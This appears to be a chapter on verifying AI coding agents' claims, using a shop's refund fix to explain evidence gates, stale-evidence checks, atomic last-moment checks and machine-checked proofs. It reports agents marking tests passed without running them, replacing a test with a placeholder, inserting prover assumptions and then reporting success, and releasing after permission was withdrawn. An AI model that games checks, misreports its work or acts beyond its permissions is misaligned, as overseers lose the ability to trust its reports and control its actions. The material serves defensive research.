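The assurance a read-back gives depends on the limits on the agent's permissions. GitHub lets a team protect its main branch with rules, such as requiring an approving review and passing tests for every change. By default, these rules do not apply to people with administrator permission, as GitHub's *About protected branches* explains. If the shop gave its agent that permission, the agent could merge 7c3e9a1 without review. The code host would correctly show the change as merged, but a finance team that took "merged" to imply "approved" would be wrong.

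According to GitHub's *Info messages for bypassing branch protections in Git* (2023), whoever pushes a change that bypasses rules sees a list of those rules. Here, that would be the agent, and the messages don't block anything. A separate setting applies the rules to administrators too, but an agent that can edit the rules could switch the setting off, merge, and switch it on again.

Test results at the code host have a similar weakness. Any person or program with write permission can set the state of any status check, so a coding agent could mark the required tests as passed without running them. The team can prevent this by naming the one application whose result counts, and GitHub then refuses the merge if the status came from anyone else. The shop's agent needs permission to push its own branches but not to edit the rules. Without permission to edit them, it can't change the conditions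 for accepting its work.

### Provider errors and interests

Providers also make mistakes. On 23 April 2026, a fault in GitHub's *merge queue*, which merges approved changes in order, produced incorrect commits when the queue squash-merged a group of more than one pull request. Later merges silently reversed earlier ones. GitHub counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories and could not safely repair all of them automatically.

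If this had happened to the refund fix, the pull request would probably still have appeared as merged, and the branch's history would have included the fix, but the current refund function would have been the old one. A script that checks only the merge record or the history would miss this. To find out whether the fix is still in place, it has to compare the current file with the one in 7c3e9a1.

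A provider's record can also differ from the actual state, as when a platform marks a release complete before the last machine has switched over. The provider may have an interest in the answer too. If a customer complains that a refund never arrived, the payment processor is a party to the dispute, even if it provides a signed receipt. When the answer is important, the shop can compare records from two separate organisations, such as the processor and the customer's bank.

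Even a correct record of a deployment does not show whether the code works well. By default, GitHub's deployment service requires every status check reported for a commit to have passed, but the requester can skip this by sending an empty list of required checks. If the commit has no checks, the request always succeeds. The shop could therefore have an accurate record that commit 7c3e9a1 is live even though nobody has tested a refund on a discounted order.

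### Delivery does not confer authority

Agents also obtain resources from providers, such as computing time, accounts and passwords. The provider's records can show that these were delivered, but someone else has to decide whether the agent may use them. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose task allows it to spend $20 on one isolated machine with read-only access. The payment, order and delivery receipt are all valid, but the provider's state shows that the machine came with an administrator credential and can act on outside networks.

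Their design puts every delivered resource into quarantine, where the agent can't use it. A separate component reads the provider's authenticated state to determine what the resource can actually do. The system decides whether to activate the resource only after this check, and the agent gets a handle to it but never receives the credential itself. If the provider's answer is missing or ambiguous, the resource stays in quarantine. The design therefore works only with providers that can give a definite final answer about each operation, including one that timed out.

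Price is a poor guide to how much power a resource gives the agent. An agent limited to one active helper could sign up for four free ones under different names. A refund restores the money, but the credential that came with the purchase may still work. Zhu and Wang prove that a monitor that sees only the transaction can't judge this reliably, because quite different resources can have identical transaction records. Their argument has the same form as Zhao and colleagues' proof about the two histories.

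In Zhu and Wang's tests, the rules accepted all 20 acceptable sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They wrote both the rules and the sequences, so the results mostly confirm that the software follows the design. The guarantees also assume that no resource reaches the agent by another route.

The shop could run into this problem while testing the refund fix. If the agent asks the cloud platform for a temporary machine, the platform may attach a default identity that can also issue real refunds. The platform would have delivered what the agent asked for, and its record would list the extra permission, but the shop would still have to read that record and remove the permission before letting the agent use the machine.

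## Tying evidence to one exact output and one decision

The finance team could hold a genuine record for each of the agent's four claims, all from the right services, and still restart refunds by mistake. All ten lies that got past Ghosh's message protocol, PCM, relied on genuine records that were out of date. For the refund fix, real evidence could mislead in several ways:

- The tests passed on an earlier commit, and the agent made one more edit afterwards.
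- The tests passed under an earlier policy, and the shop has since added a required test for discounted orders.
- The reviewer's approval has expired, or somebody has already used it for another release.
- The platform deployed the fix, but an engineer has since rolled it back.

In security, a *replay* means presenting an old record as if it were new. It requires no forgery and can be an accident, for example when an agent resumes a task, finds yesterday's test log and presents it as current. A gate therefore has to check who wrote each record, what it is about and whether it still holds.

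### Koch's admission model

Koch's model, published in September 2026, sets out when a gate may count a piece of evidence. It starts with the *subject state*, which identifies the exact thing the decision concerns:

σ = (kind, reference, digest)

For the refund fix, the kind is a Git commit, the reference could be the name of the agent's branch, and the digest is the full commit hash, which 7c3e9a1 abbreviates.

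The decision also needs fixed rules, which Koch calls the *frozen baseline*:

B = (R, C, ρ, π, P)

R is the set of requirements, C the acceptance criteria, ρ the risk level and π a digest of the policy. P describes the properties that evidence must establish. The baseline freezes when verification begins. If the fix then fails the test for discounted orders, neither the agent nor the developer can drop that test to get this fix accepted, although they can propose a change for later work.

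Each claim c has a set of required properties, Req(c). An evidence item e lists the properties it is meant to establish, and a separate profile, Cap, holds the fixed list for its source. The gate trusts only the overlap:

TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

If a CI result also lists "a person approved", the overlap leaves out that claim, while Koch's strict version rejects the whole item. The profiles have to be stored where the agent can't edit them, or the agent could add "a person approved" to the CI service's list.

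The evidence for a claim is *sufficient* if the trusted properties of all the passing items that support it cover everything the claim requires:

Req(c) ⊆ ⋃ TrustedProps(e), for every e that supports c and has the result "pass"

If "tests pass" also requires that the test environment match production, the shop can combine the CI result with a separate record of the environment.

Under this formula alone, a failure could never count against a claim, because adding items to a union never makes it smaller. If an agent ran an unreliable test five times and it passed only once, that pass would satisfy the formula. Koch therefore also requires that no supporting item report a failure or an error. This rule works only if the gate receives the failed runs, so the shop's script should get the full list of runs from the CI service, not from the agent.

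Sufficient evidence must also be *admissible*. Its subject and policy digests must match exactly, and it must be intact, be recent enough, apply to the right environment and meet the required level of independence. If nobody knows whether something the evidence depends on has changed, the gate must not treat it as unchanged.

The gate records its decision in a receipt, which lists the evidence it admitted, rejected or found stale. An authorized person can let work through despite a missing item, but the gate then records "waived" instead of "pass", and nobody can waive the checks on identity and integrity. Koch reports contract tests, which confirm that the software makes the decisions the rules prescribe in prepared cases. There are no production results, so it is unknown whether the model reduces defects or how much it slows a team down.

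### The refund fix at the gate

Suppose the finance team's script applies these rules at 14:30, just before it would restart refunds.

| Claim | Required source | Commit in the record | Time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | CI service | 7c3e9a1 | Run finished at 13:40 | Admit |
| Approved | Code host's review record | 7c3e9a1 | Given at 13:55, still standing at 14:30 | Admit |
| Merged | Code host's main branch | 7c3e9a1 | Read at 14:30 | Admit |
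| Deployed | Cloud platform | 7c3e9a1 | Read at 14:30 | Admit |

The test run is a finished event, so its record stays true of that commit. An approval, a branch and a deployment can change, so the script has to read their current state. If the platform reports only the built program's digest, the script also needs the build's provenance to connect that program to commit 7c3e9a1.

Now suppose the agent changed one line at 14:00, perhaps to round refunds to the nearest cent. This created a new commit, e15d08b, which the agent merged and deployed.

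| Claim | Commit in the record | Verdict for e15d08b |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 7c3e9a1 | Stale |
| Approved | 7c3e9a1 | Stale |
| Merged | e15d08b | Admit |
| Deployed | e15d08b | Admit |

The agent can still report "tests pass, approved, merged, deployed", and each of those things did happen. But customers are getting code that nobody has tested or approved, so refunds stay paused until CI runs again and the reviewer looks at the new line.

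A script that only checks whether the main branch contains 7c3e9a1 would miss this. If the agent added e15d08b on top of 7c3e9a1, the branch's history contains both commits, so the check still passes. The script has to compare the tested and approved commit with the one that is running.

In *Loop Engineering*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a case from their employer, MewDesign, which sells an AI design product. Its agents coordinate through records on GitHub, and an approval counts only if it comes from a trusted account, names the current commit and the right environment, covers the requested action, and is recent and unused. One change had already passed its checks in the test environment when a review led to a new commit, so the workflow discarded the old approval and test evidence. About an hour later, the reviewing agent found that the CI results still referred to an earlier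 state of the target branch and stopped.

This is a single incident, so it does not show how often the workflow would catch such a change. MewDesign's automation also posts to GitHub through a person's account, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the authorship data can't cleanly separate a person's text from an agent's. A check for a trusted account is weak evidence of a human decision if agents write from the same account.

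### Claims that expire with the code they cover

Exact matching also discards evidence that is still good. If the agent corrects a typo on a help page, the project gets a new commit, and the refund tests' result no longer counts because it is tied to the old one. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) avoids some of this waste by tying each claim to the code it depends on.

Assay divides a project into modules, which are usually folders, and works out which modules import which others. Suppose the shop's refund module uses its discount module, which uses its currency module. Let h(m) be a digest of the files in module m. Assay then computes a second digest, the cone hash k(m), which also covers everything m depends on:

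k(currency) = H(h(currency))

k(discount) = H(h(discount), k(currency))

k(refund) = H(h(refund), k(discount))

A claim such as "refund tests pass" includes the value of k(refund) when the tests ran. Editing the currency module changes all three values, so the claim expires, but editing the help page changes none of them. Tiwari and colleagues prove that a claim goes stale exactly when its own code or something that code depends on has changed, provided that the map of imports is complete and no two inputs share a digest.

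They tested the method by picking four modules at random in each of five public projects and treating them as edited.

| Project | Modules | Claims to recheck with cone hashes | Needed rechecks missed if a claim covers only its own module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 35 | 16.6% | 27.8% |
| Flask | 16 | 66.7% | 45.7% |
| Gin | 7 | 81.9% | 29.3% |
| Axum | 90 | 66.3% | 67.6% |
| FastAPI | 195 | 7.9% | 22.7% |

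The saving over rechecking everything is large for FastAPI, where most modules are separate documentation examples. It is small for Gin, partly because four edits touch more than half of its seven modules.

The proofs are reliable only if the import map is accurate. Assay finds imports in most languages by searching for text patterns, which miss code that a program loads in unusual ways. The files also don't contain everything a result depends on. If the shop kept its discount rates in a database, a new rate could break refunds without changing any digest.

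Assay's merge gate uses no language model. In 12 scripted scenarios, it blocked all nine dishonest changes and ended up admitting the three honest ones. In one of the nine, the agent broke the code, substituted a placeholder for the test that would have caught the fault, and got approval from a reviewer who did not look at the change. The gate blocked it because fewer tests ran than before. An agent that added enough empty tests might get past that check. Tiwari and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the defences.

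Evidence can also expire when the checker changes. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI auditor whose findings can block a merge. When the operator switches the auditor from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4.1, the paper's system stops counting evidence of the auditor's reliability collected under the old model. If required evidence is then missing, the result is "inconclusive", and the team's policy determines whether to block the merge or allow a recorded exception. Recalculating the result took at most 1.1 milliseconds for one gate and 1.62 seconds for 1,000, although collecting new evidence takes much longer.

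### Does gating improve the work?

Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-or-Stop*, measured how a gate affects the work itself. In their loop, an agent plans, carries out, reviews and reflects on a piece of work before calling it done. "Reviewed" and "done" are only claims until the gate has fresh evidence tied to the current source code. Without it, the loop must repair the work, report a lesser result or stop.

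They ran an *ablation*, an experiment that compares versions of a system with and without particular parts. It had 9,240 cells, or individual runs under a given setting. They looked for work that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and that the loop then amplified instead of stopping. For each version, they compared 1,800 runs in which they had injected a problem.

| Version | Runs with amplified faulty work |
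|---|---|
| Naive loop with a computing budget | 31 of 1,800 (1.7%) |
| Loop with a reviewer added | 14 of 1,800 (0.8%) |
| Loop with a gate that enforces the review | 2 of 1,800 (0.1%) |

Huang and colleagues preregistered the comparison between the naive and gated loops, and found a difference of 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.5). The gap between the other two versions suggests that much of the benefit comes from making the review binding, perhaps because a loop can otherwise continue despite an objection. The gate also seems to add little overhead, as Proof-or-Stop's project page reports almost the same token use as with an advisory reviewer.

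The absolute gain is small because even the naive loop amplified faulty work in fewer than one run in 50. The ablation tested one family of models and repeated the same 24 tasks over many runs, so a few difficult tasks could account for most of the failures. The researchers also used the system on their own development work and resolved 94.8% of 1,007 review findings, but they had no comparison group.

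In a separate test, the software rejected all 18 kinds of alteration to the loop's signed receipts. The signing keys were local, so the result covers only receipts edited without the key or damaged by accident. The signatures do not protect the shop from an agent or contractor that can use the key.

Assay has the same limit. It also signs with HMAC, which uses a single secret for both signing and checking, so anyone who can verify an entry can also forge one. Tiwari and colleagues recommend keeping the secret in the process that runs the agent's tool calls, but their software does not enforce this.

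### Checking again at the moment of the effect

A gate's decision can be out of date seconds after it is made. The reviewer might withdraw approval at 14:29:58, after the script has read the record but before it restarts refunds. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that the gap between check and use is long for agents that operate web browsers, because the model needs seconds or more to interpret a page and choose an action, and the page can change in the meantime.

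Better behaviour by the agent helps only a little. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that combining rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tools reduced such flaws from 12% to 8% of runs on a 66-task benchmark. Checks are safer when the service that makes the change does them itself, in one *atomic* step that nothing can interrupt. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this with a database. When they forced changes into the gap between a check and a separate write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. Several kinds of atomic check reduced this to zero for the hazards they covered.

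Koch's list for the last check includes the subject and policy digests, whether the authority is still valid, whether anyone has used the approval, and whether the action is within its scope. *Before Agents Act* (2026) describes a certificate that can carry much of this information. The certificate contains a digest of the proposed action, the expected versions of the relevant state, an expiry time and a nonce. The gateway atomically marks the nonce as used before it forwards the action, so a second attempt with the same certificate fails.

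*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, an approval remained in effect after a change that should have invalidated it. For example, a user approved a script, and the product ran it after someone had rewritten it.

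Santos-Grueiro then tested agents that fixed real bugs and published the result. Partway through, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to production. In 12 runs across GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the service checked only the state of the repository. All 12 ended with an unauthorised release, and the code passed its tests each time. When the service also checked the permission in the same step as the release, there were no unauthorised releases. In 11 of 12 runs, the agents published to a test environment instead, as their instructions allowed.

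Telling the agent about a change can also work, but less reliably. In a separate set of 36 tasks on an unprotected service, a notice reduced unauthorised completions from 30 to 0 for Sonnet, but only from 26 to 15 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model. Qwen often sent the final request before the notice could arrive.

The last check must also avoid combining facts from different approvals. Suppose one reviewer approved commit 7c3e9a1, and that approval still stands. Another reviewer approved the current commit, e15d08b, and then withdrew. A gate that separately checks whether there is a standing approval and whether someone approved the current commit could find both true, although no standing approval covers e15d08b. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires one complete justification in which every fact belongs to the same approval.

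An atomic check is harder when approval and action happen in different services. The shop's approval is recorded at the code host and its deployment happens on the cloud platform, and neither can freeze the other's records. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a short-lived permit for one exact action, and the service that acts uses up the permit as it makes the change. If the permit lasts 30 seconds, a reviewer who withdraws approval just after it is issued may be too late to stop the release. A shorter lifetime reduces that risk, but more permits will expire unused.

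### The price of strict gates

Zheng and colleagues also counted how often a last-moment check blocks an action that would have been safe. They used 16 operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, and made harmless and harmful changes just before the write.

| What the atomic check compares | Safe actions blocked after a harmless change | Unlisted hazards let through |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anything in the system has changed | 100% | 2 of 5 |
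| Whether this record's version has changed | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| Whether the listed safety conditions still hold | 0% | 5 of 5 |

All three stopped every hazard the researchers had listed in advance. Checking conditions saves the most good work, but it depends on someone having thought of every condition. For instance, the shop could reasonably let an approval stay valid after a new comment on the pull request, but not after a new commit. The 80% also depends on the mix of changes in the experiment and will differ elsewhere.

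The version number must come from the system that served the data, not from the agent. When Zheng and colleagues used the version that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes its guess matched the new version.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a much greater drawback in *LoopSkill*. The system lets only one component change a task's official status, and each report must match the current task, version, role and digest. The researchers gave three setups the same bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, with 30 minutes for each.

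| Setup | Correct fixes | Completed LoopSkill's process |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 | Does not apply |
| Agent with an independent reviewer | 11 of 19 | Does not apply |
| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

LoopSkill never reached its official end state, even in the seven runs where the fix was correct. Eight runs stalled because reports or digests did not match the expected ones, six because of problems with setup and identity, and three because the system couldn't confirm whether a message had arrived. Two others broke startup or access rules. Many of these failures happened because the language model had to copy identifiers and choose digests for strict forms. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving those tasks to ordinary software while keeping the checks.

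The comparison is exploratory. The team had planned 140 runs but cut the number to 60 after seeing interim results. In the 18 tasks with a valid result for both setups, the reviewer setup succeeded on four where LoopSkill failed, and LoopSkill succeeded on none where the reviewer setup failed. This difference could be chance (p = 0.125). The study also doesn't measure how many bad results LoopSkill would have stopped, and LoopSkill might have done better with a longer time limit.

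Proof-or-Stop's modest token use suggests that gates need not add this much overhead. *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) also found that its similar certificate system completed as many test tasks as a simpler design that checked the current policy. Small details can still delay a release. At MewDesign, a person replied to a plan at 05:59 with the approval phrase plus extra words. The workflow did not accept the reply, and the agent could not start building until an exact one arrived at 08:03.

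Gates also need maintenance. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish outdated gates, which reject good work, from hollow gates, which no longer test anything. Hollow gates go unnoticed because they don't prompt the complaints that outdated ones do. If a developer moved the shop's refund code to a new file and the required test still ran the old copy, the test would pass whatever the new code did. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect hollow gates to be the more common problem, though they haven't yet measured it. They propose replaying a fixed set of examples as the project changes and tracking how many bad ones each gate still stops. The shop could keep the original refund bug as one of these examples and regularly submit it to the gate.

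## What outside evidence still leaves unproved

Suppose that at 14:30 all four records are genuine, current and about 7c3e9a1, so the finance team restarts refunds. The next morning, a customer returns one of two items bought with a discount code, and the shop refunds the wrong amount. The CI service did run the tests, but none of them included a partial return.

### Knowing the right answer

Every test needs an input and a *test oracle*, which is whatever decides whether the output is correct. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) explains that many systems have no oracle that is easy to apply, so checking an answer requires working it out again or making a laborious judgement about its meaning.

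Suppose the customer bought items priced at $60 and $40 with a code for $10 off, paid $90, and returned the $40 item. The shop could refund $40 (the full price), $36 (after spreading the discount over both items in proportion) or $30 (after taking the whole discount off the returned item). A general rule can exclude some answers, such as the rule that refunds should add up to $90 if the customer returns both items. Refunding full prices breaks this rule because it gives $100, but $36 + $54 and $30 + $60 both satisfy it. Someone who knows the shop's policy has to choose between them. If the agent guesses $30 and writes it into both the function and the test, the test will pass in any environment, however well protected.

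Tests from established projects also contain mistakes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark whose 731 public tasks come from real software projects, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests let incomplete fixes pass, and others reject correct ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* examined problems in an older benchmark that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked those problems because they looked suspicious, so the figure doesn't describe the whole benchmark. Many of the tests were written to check one particular change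 and may have been adequate for that purpose.

Teams increasingly ask language models to write tests, usually by showing them the current code. To measure what happens when that code is wrong, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, took 145 changes from three open-source projects, planted small faults that the existing tests missed, and had a model write tests from the faulty versions. Between 8% and 17% of the new tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Existing tools that generate tests this way would do even worse, because they discard any test that fails on the current code, including those that reveal a fault.

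After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the bad tests still enforced their faults. If a model had written the shop's tests from the old refund function, one of them might pass only with the excessive refund, and the agent's correct fix would then fail in CI. The faults in this study were artificial, and the simulated developer accepted every test without reading it, so a careful team should do better.

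Asking a model for the expected result alone doesn't avoid the problem. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), two small open models proposed expected outputs for programming tasks, and their answers matched those of a panel of accepted programs for only 28% to 59% of the inputs. Larger models would probably score higher, but they would still have to guess the shop's discount policy unless someone had written it down.

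### Tests written before seeing the code

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) tried to keep a builder's assumptions out of the tests by having a separate verifier do the testing in two phases.

In Phase A, the verifier receives the written specification and the name of the component to test, but not the code. It writes tests that nobody may change afterwards. In Phase B, it can read the code and add tests that target it. It also receives up to six *mutants*, copies of the program that each contain one small deliberate change its tests did not detect, and can add tests that catch them. When a test fails, the builder learns the input, the observed behaviour and the requirement the code violated. The builder never sees the test itself, because it could then write code just to pass that test.

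The experiment used three small services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. Each had a correct reference version and seeded faults, 46 in all, which a basic test suite did not catch. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. The verifier was either a fresh session of the same model or GPT-5.5, from another company.

| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults caught | Correct programs blocked |
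|---|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% | 0 of 15 |
| Same model, Phase A only | 90.6% | 13 of 15 |
| Same model, Phase B only | 93.7% | 11 of 15 |
| Same model, both phases | 95.4% | 14 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 85.1% | 4 of 15 |

Sion and April registered two comparisons in advance. The same-model verifier with both phases did better than the builder's tests on 11 faults, worse on one and equally well on 34 (p = 0.006). All 15 programs that the builder delivered were correct, so the verifier's benefit is in catching faults that a later change might introduce. For example, the builder correctly tied payment keys, which prevent repeat payments, to the user, but it never tested this. Two seeded faults tied such keys, or the markers for paging through a list, to a login session instead. Over five runs, the builder's tests missed these faults in all 10 cases, and the verifier's tests caught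 them in six.

GPT-5.5, the verifier from another provider, did worse than the same-model verifier on 13 faults and better on none. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been weaker at this task. Their result still suggests that a fresh session with the specification is worth trying before paying for a second provider.

The blocked programs are the main drawback. Most of the blocks came from a bug in the researchers' test software, which ran every test without its arguments. The bug accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had counted as invalid. In one run the builder identified the problem and refused to change its code. With the bug fixed, the two-phase verifier still blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs, though GPT-5.5 blocked none. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests had a wrong oracle, but a single such test can stop a release. If each test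 independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a suite of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong test.

A person therefore needs to see which tests failed and why the builder disputes them. Phase A also exposed gaps in the specification, producing at least one open question in 91% of runs. For the shop, a useful question would be how to split a discount between two items. But no verifier produced the question Sion and April gave as an example, which was whether an administrator may read everyone's documents.

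### Gates that accept an empty file

A sensible check can still pass on empty output. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj et al.) describes a task in which an agent had to repair a set of accounts. The gate required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so deleting the accounts was the easiest way to pass.

They call such a gate *vacuous*, meaning that the condition it checks is true even when the work is missing or empty. An agent that deletes its work will then pass on the first attempt. The shop's gate would have this fault if it required only that no refund test had failed, because that is also true when no refund test ran. To fix this, the gate should first check that the work exists, for instance by requiring specific refund tests to appear in the results.

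One gate meant to catch invented legal citations built its search pattern from a list of known law reports, then checked every citation it found against the same list. A made-up case in a series missing from the list never matched the pattern, so the gate never checked it. Reviewers easily miss this kind of problem because the search and the check each look reasonable on their own.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 gate defects in their own catalogue of 69 automated tasks, which had already passed review and shipped. They describe all 47 as vacuous, but in their breakdown the gate accepted bad work in 34 cases, 14 of them after a partial repair. In another 11, the gate reported that it could not run when it should have rejected the work, and in two it rejected good work.

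### What a quoted error rate measures

To find these defects, Bhardwaj and colleagues altered work that a gate had correctly accepted so that it no longer served its purpose. Most alterations were mechanical, such as emptying a file or replacing its contents with filler text. AI agents wrote another 38 after seeing the task's purpose but not the gate. After the researchers repaired the gates, the gates accepted none of the 209 altered versions, which puts the false acceptance rate below 1.8% with 95% confidence.

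The researchers then left the gates unchanged and tried a new type of alteration, which kept the structure of the work but removed its content. The gates accepted 14 of 60 altered samples, or 23.3% (95% confidence interval 14.4% to 35.4%). One gate passed a data-processing agreement that had every required heading but no text under any of them. The researchers had earlier repaired the same fault in a gate for operating manuals, but had not checked similar gates for it.

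Neither the 0% nor the 23.3% is the error rate in ordinary use. The researchers measured the 0% on alterations they had already used to find and fix faults in the gates, so it shows only that those alterations exposed no further faults. The 23.3% comes from a new family of alterations designed to target a weakness. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would require a representative sample of the mistakes agents actually make. If a vendor tells the shop that its gate accepts under 2% of bad changes, the shop should ask which bad changes the vendor tried and whether it had already tuned the gate on them.

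The results also depend on how researchers count cases. At one stage, 84 of 233 altered or harmlessly edited files were marked "could not run" and excluded from the error rate, which looked perfect partly because these difficult cases were missing. In the later experiment, the first count was 21 false acceptances out of 67. The researchers examined all 21 and removed seven whose labels were wrong. For example, one rule banned fixed delays in test code, and a file with its contents removed complies with that rule, so accepting it was correct.

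Quoted rates also usually leave out how many attempts the agent gets. If a gate accepts a faulty submission with probability α, and the agent submits m faulty versions, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − α)^m,

provided the gate's mistakes are independent. With α at 5% and ten attempts, this is about 40%. It could be higher if the agent learns from each rejection what the gate looks for, though Bhardwaj and colleagues have not measured that effect.

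Adding a model judge might help with hollow documents, since a model that reads a contract would probably notice that it has no clauses. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that requiring work to pass both the fixed gate and the judge never lets in more bad work than the gate alone. But their theorem assumes nothing about the judge's quality, so if the gate accepts 23.3% of some kind of bad work, the pair might accept just as much. If passing either one were enough, the guarantee would no longer hold, and an attacker could get past the gate by persuading the judge. The researchers' software therefore doesn't allow them to be combined that way.

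### Committing in advance to the full set of records

Even a good gate can reach the wrong answer if someone has removed the unfavourable results. Suppose the shop's contractor runs an unreliable refund test ten times on a faulty function, and the test passes once. The contractor sends only the record of that pass, which is genuine, signed and for the right commit.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *CLAIMRECEIPT*, separate two questions about such evidence. *Sufficiency* asks whether the records contain enough to work out if a claim is true. *Coverage* asks whether all the records are there. To define sufficiency, let τ be a complete run, c(τ) the truth of the claim for that run, and φ(τ) the part of the run that the records preserve. The records are sufficient if, for any two possible runs,

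φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂).

A log that stores only "refunded $36" doesn't show whether the refund was correct, because an incorrect refund could leave the same entry. The log would also need to include the price, the discount and the shop's rule.

No single record can establish coverage. ClaimReceipt therefore starts with a signed *manifest* that lists every planned run and sets the rules for retries and analysis. Each run gets a signed ticket before it starts and must end with a signed receipt, whatever the outcome. A verifier compares the receipts with the manifest and returns "pass", "invalid" or "inconclusive" for each claim.

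Zhu and Chang tried this on 30 simulated sales between AI agents. They signed the manifest and had it timestamped by an outside service before issuing the first ticket. With all 30 receipts, the coverage check passed. When they removed the last receipt, the other 29 still formed a valid chain in which each receipt matched the one before, so an ordinary check for tampering would have found nothing wrong. The verifier returned "inconclusive" because the manifest listed a run with no receipt. When they instead withheld the buyers' private data, the coverage check still passed, but the verifier could no longer confirm any claim about profits or savings.

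The verifier also checked 1,392 records from earlier experiments and matched all five verdicts that people had reached by hand. One of those experiments compared sales with and without a safeguard, but the two groups used different offer formats, so the comparison was invalid even though the records were accurate. In the new trial, making and signing the receipts added only 0.021% to the time the model took and required about 10 kilobytes of storage per sale.

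The contractor could commit in the same way to running each refund test three times on 7c3e9a1 and reporting every result. This would reveal a missing result, but the contractor could still test several versions in secret and sign the manifest only after finding one that usually passed. Zhu and Chang accept that their system can't detect a run that never reaches the ticketing service, or a manifest that was biased from the start. One operator held all the keys in their trial, so the separation of roles existed only in the software. The specification may also be hard to follow. In an exploratory test, a language model that had read it predicted the verifier's answer in only 3 of 11 cases.

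### What a proof removes

A test checks code on some inputs, whereas a *machine-checked proof* covers all of them. Someone writes a precise specification, such as "the refund is never negative and never exceeds what the customer paid". A program called a prover then works out what must be true for the code to meet the specification, and tries to prove each of these *proof obligations*. The finance team doesn't have to trust the agent that wrote the code, because the prover checks the code itself.

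In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used this method to have AI agents write security software in SPARK, a version of Ada designed for proof. The software included encryption routines and the protocols behind secure web connections and private networks. The prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed specifications but wrote no code or proofs for the agents' modules. Supervising the work on one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, took about six hours. A junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work, although this is a single comparison.

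The proofs for the hash functions, the AES cipher and a key-exchange function show that the code computes the specified result for every input. The proofs for the newer encryption schemes and all the network protocols show only that the code is free of certain run-time errors, such as arithmetic overflow or reading outside an array. That is still valuable, because such errors often cause security holes and testing cannot rule them out completely.

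Several defects survived verification. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for deriving encryption keys, computing HASH(K, X, H, session) where the standard requires HASH(K, H, X, session). Every proof obligation passed, and the initial exchange between the two machines seemed to work, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp connected the program to OpenSSH, an independent implementation. The specification omitted the formula, so the prover had nothing to check the code against. FrodoKEM had a similar fault. Its encoder was right for the scheme's smallest setting but wrong for the larger ones, and only published test values for the larger settings exposed the error.

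The agent also weakened the proof itself. When it could not prove some obligations, it inserted statements that made the prover assume them, then reported success. Philipp caught this and banned the practice in the agent's instructions. The agent later excluded sections of code from the proof, which is sometimes legitimate, so a person has to review each case. A gate that checks only for "all obligations proved" would not detect the assumptions or the exclusions.

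For the refund function, a proof could rule out negative refunds and refunds larger than the payment, and show that the code splits a discount proportionally for every possible order. But if the shop's policy is to take the whole discount off the returned item, the refunds would be wrong even though the proof holds. Somebody has to check that the specification matches what the shop intends. The guarantee also depends on the compiler, which turns the source code into the program that runs. Philipp's compiler had not been proved correct, and secrets might still leak through the program's timing.

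### Who vouches for the signer

Each record also depends on a party that the finance team has to trust. The CI service's administrators could alter a test result, the code host could misstate an approval, and the cloud platform could report the wrong version. Processor flaws and stolen keys can also make records unreliable. The shop could hire an auditor to examine the CI service, but it would then have to trust the auditor. Sion and April had this problem with their own test software, whose bug came to light partly because the builder being tested objected.

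Technical evidence alone can't end this regress, so at some point the team has to trust a party for other reasons, such as its record, its interests or what it stands to lose. Trusting the cloud platform instead of the agent is still an improvement. The platform has little interest in whether this particular fix succeeds, and thousands of other customers would notice if its deployment records were often wrong.

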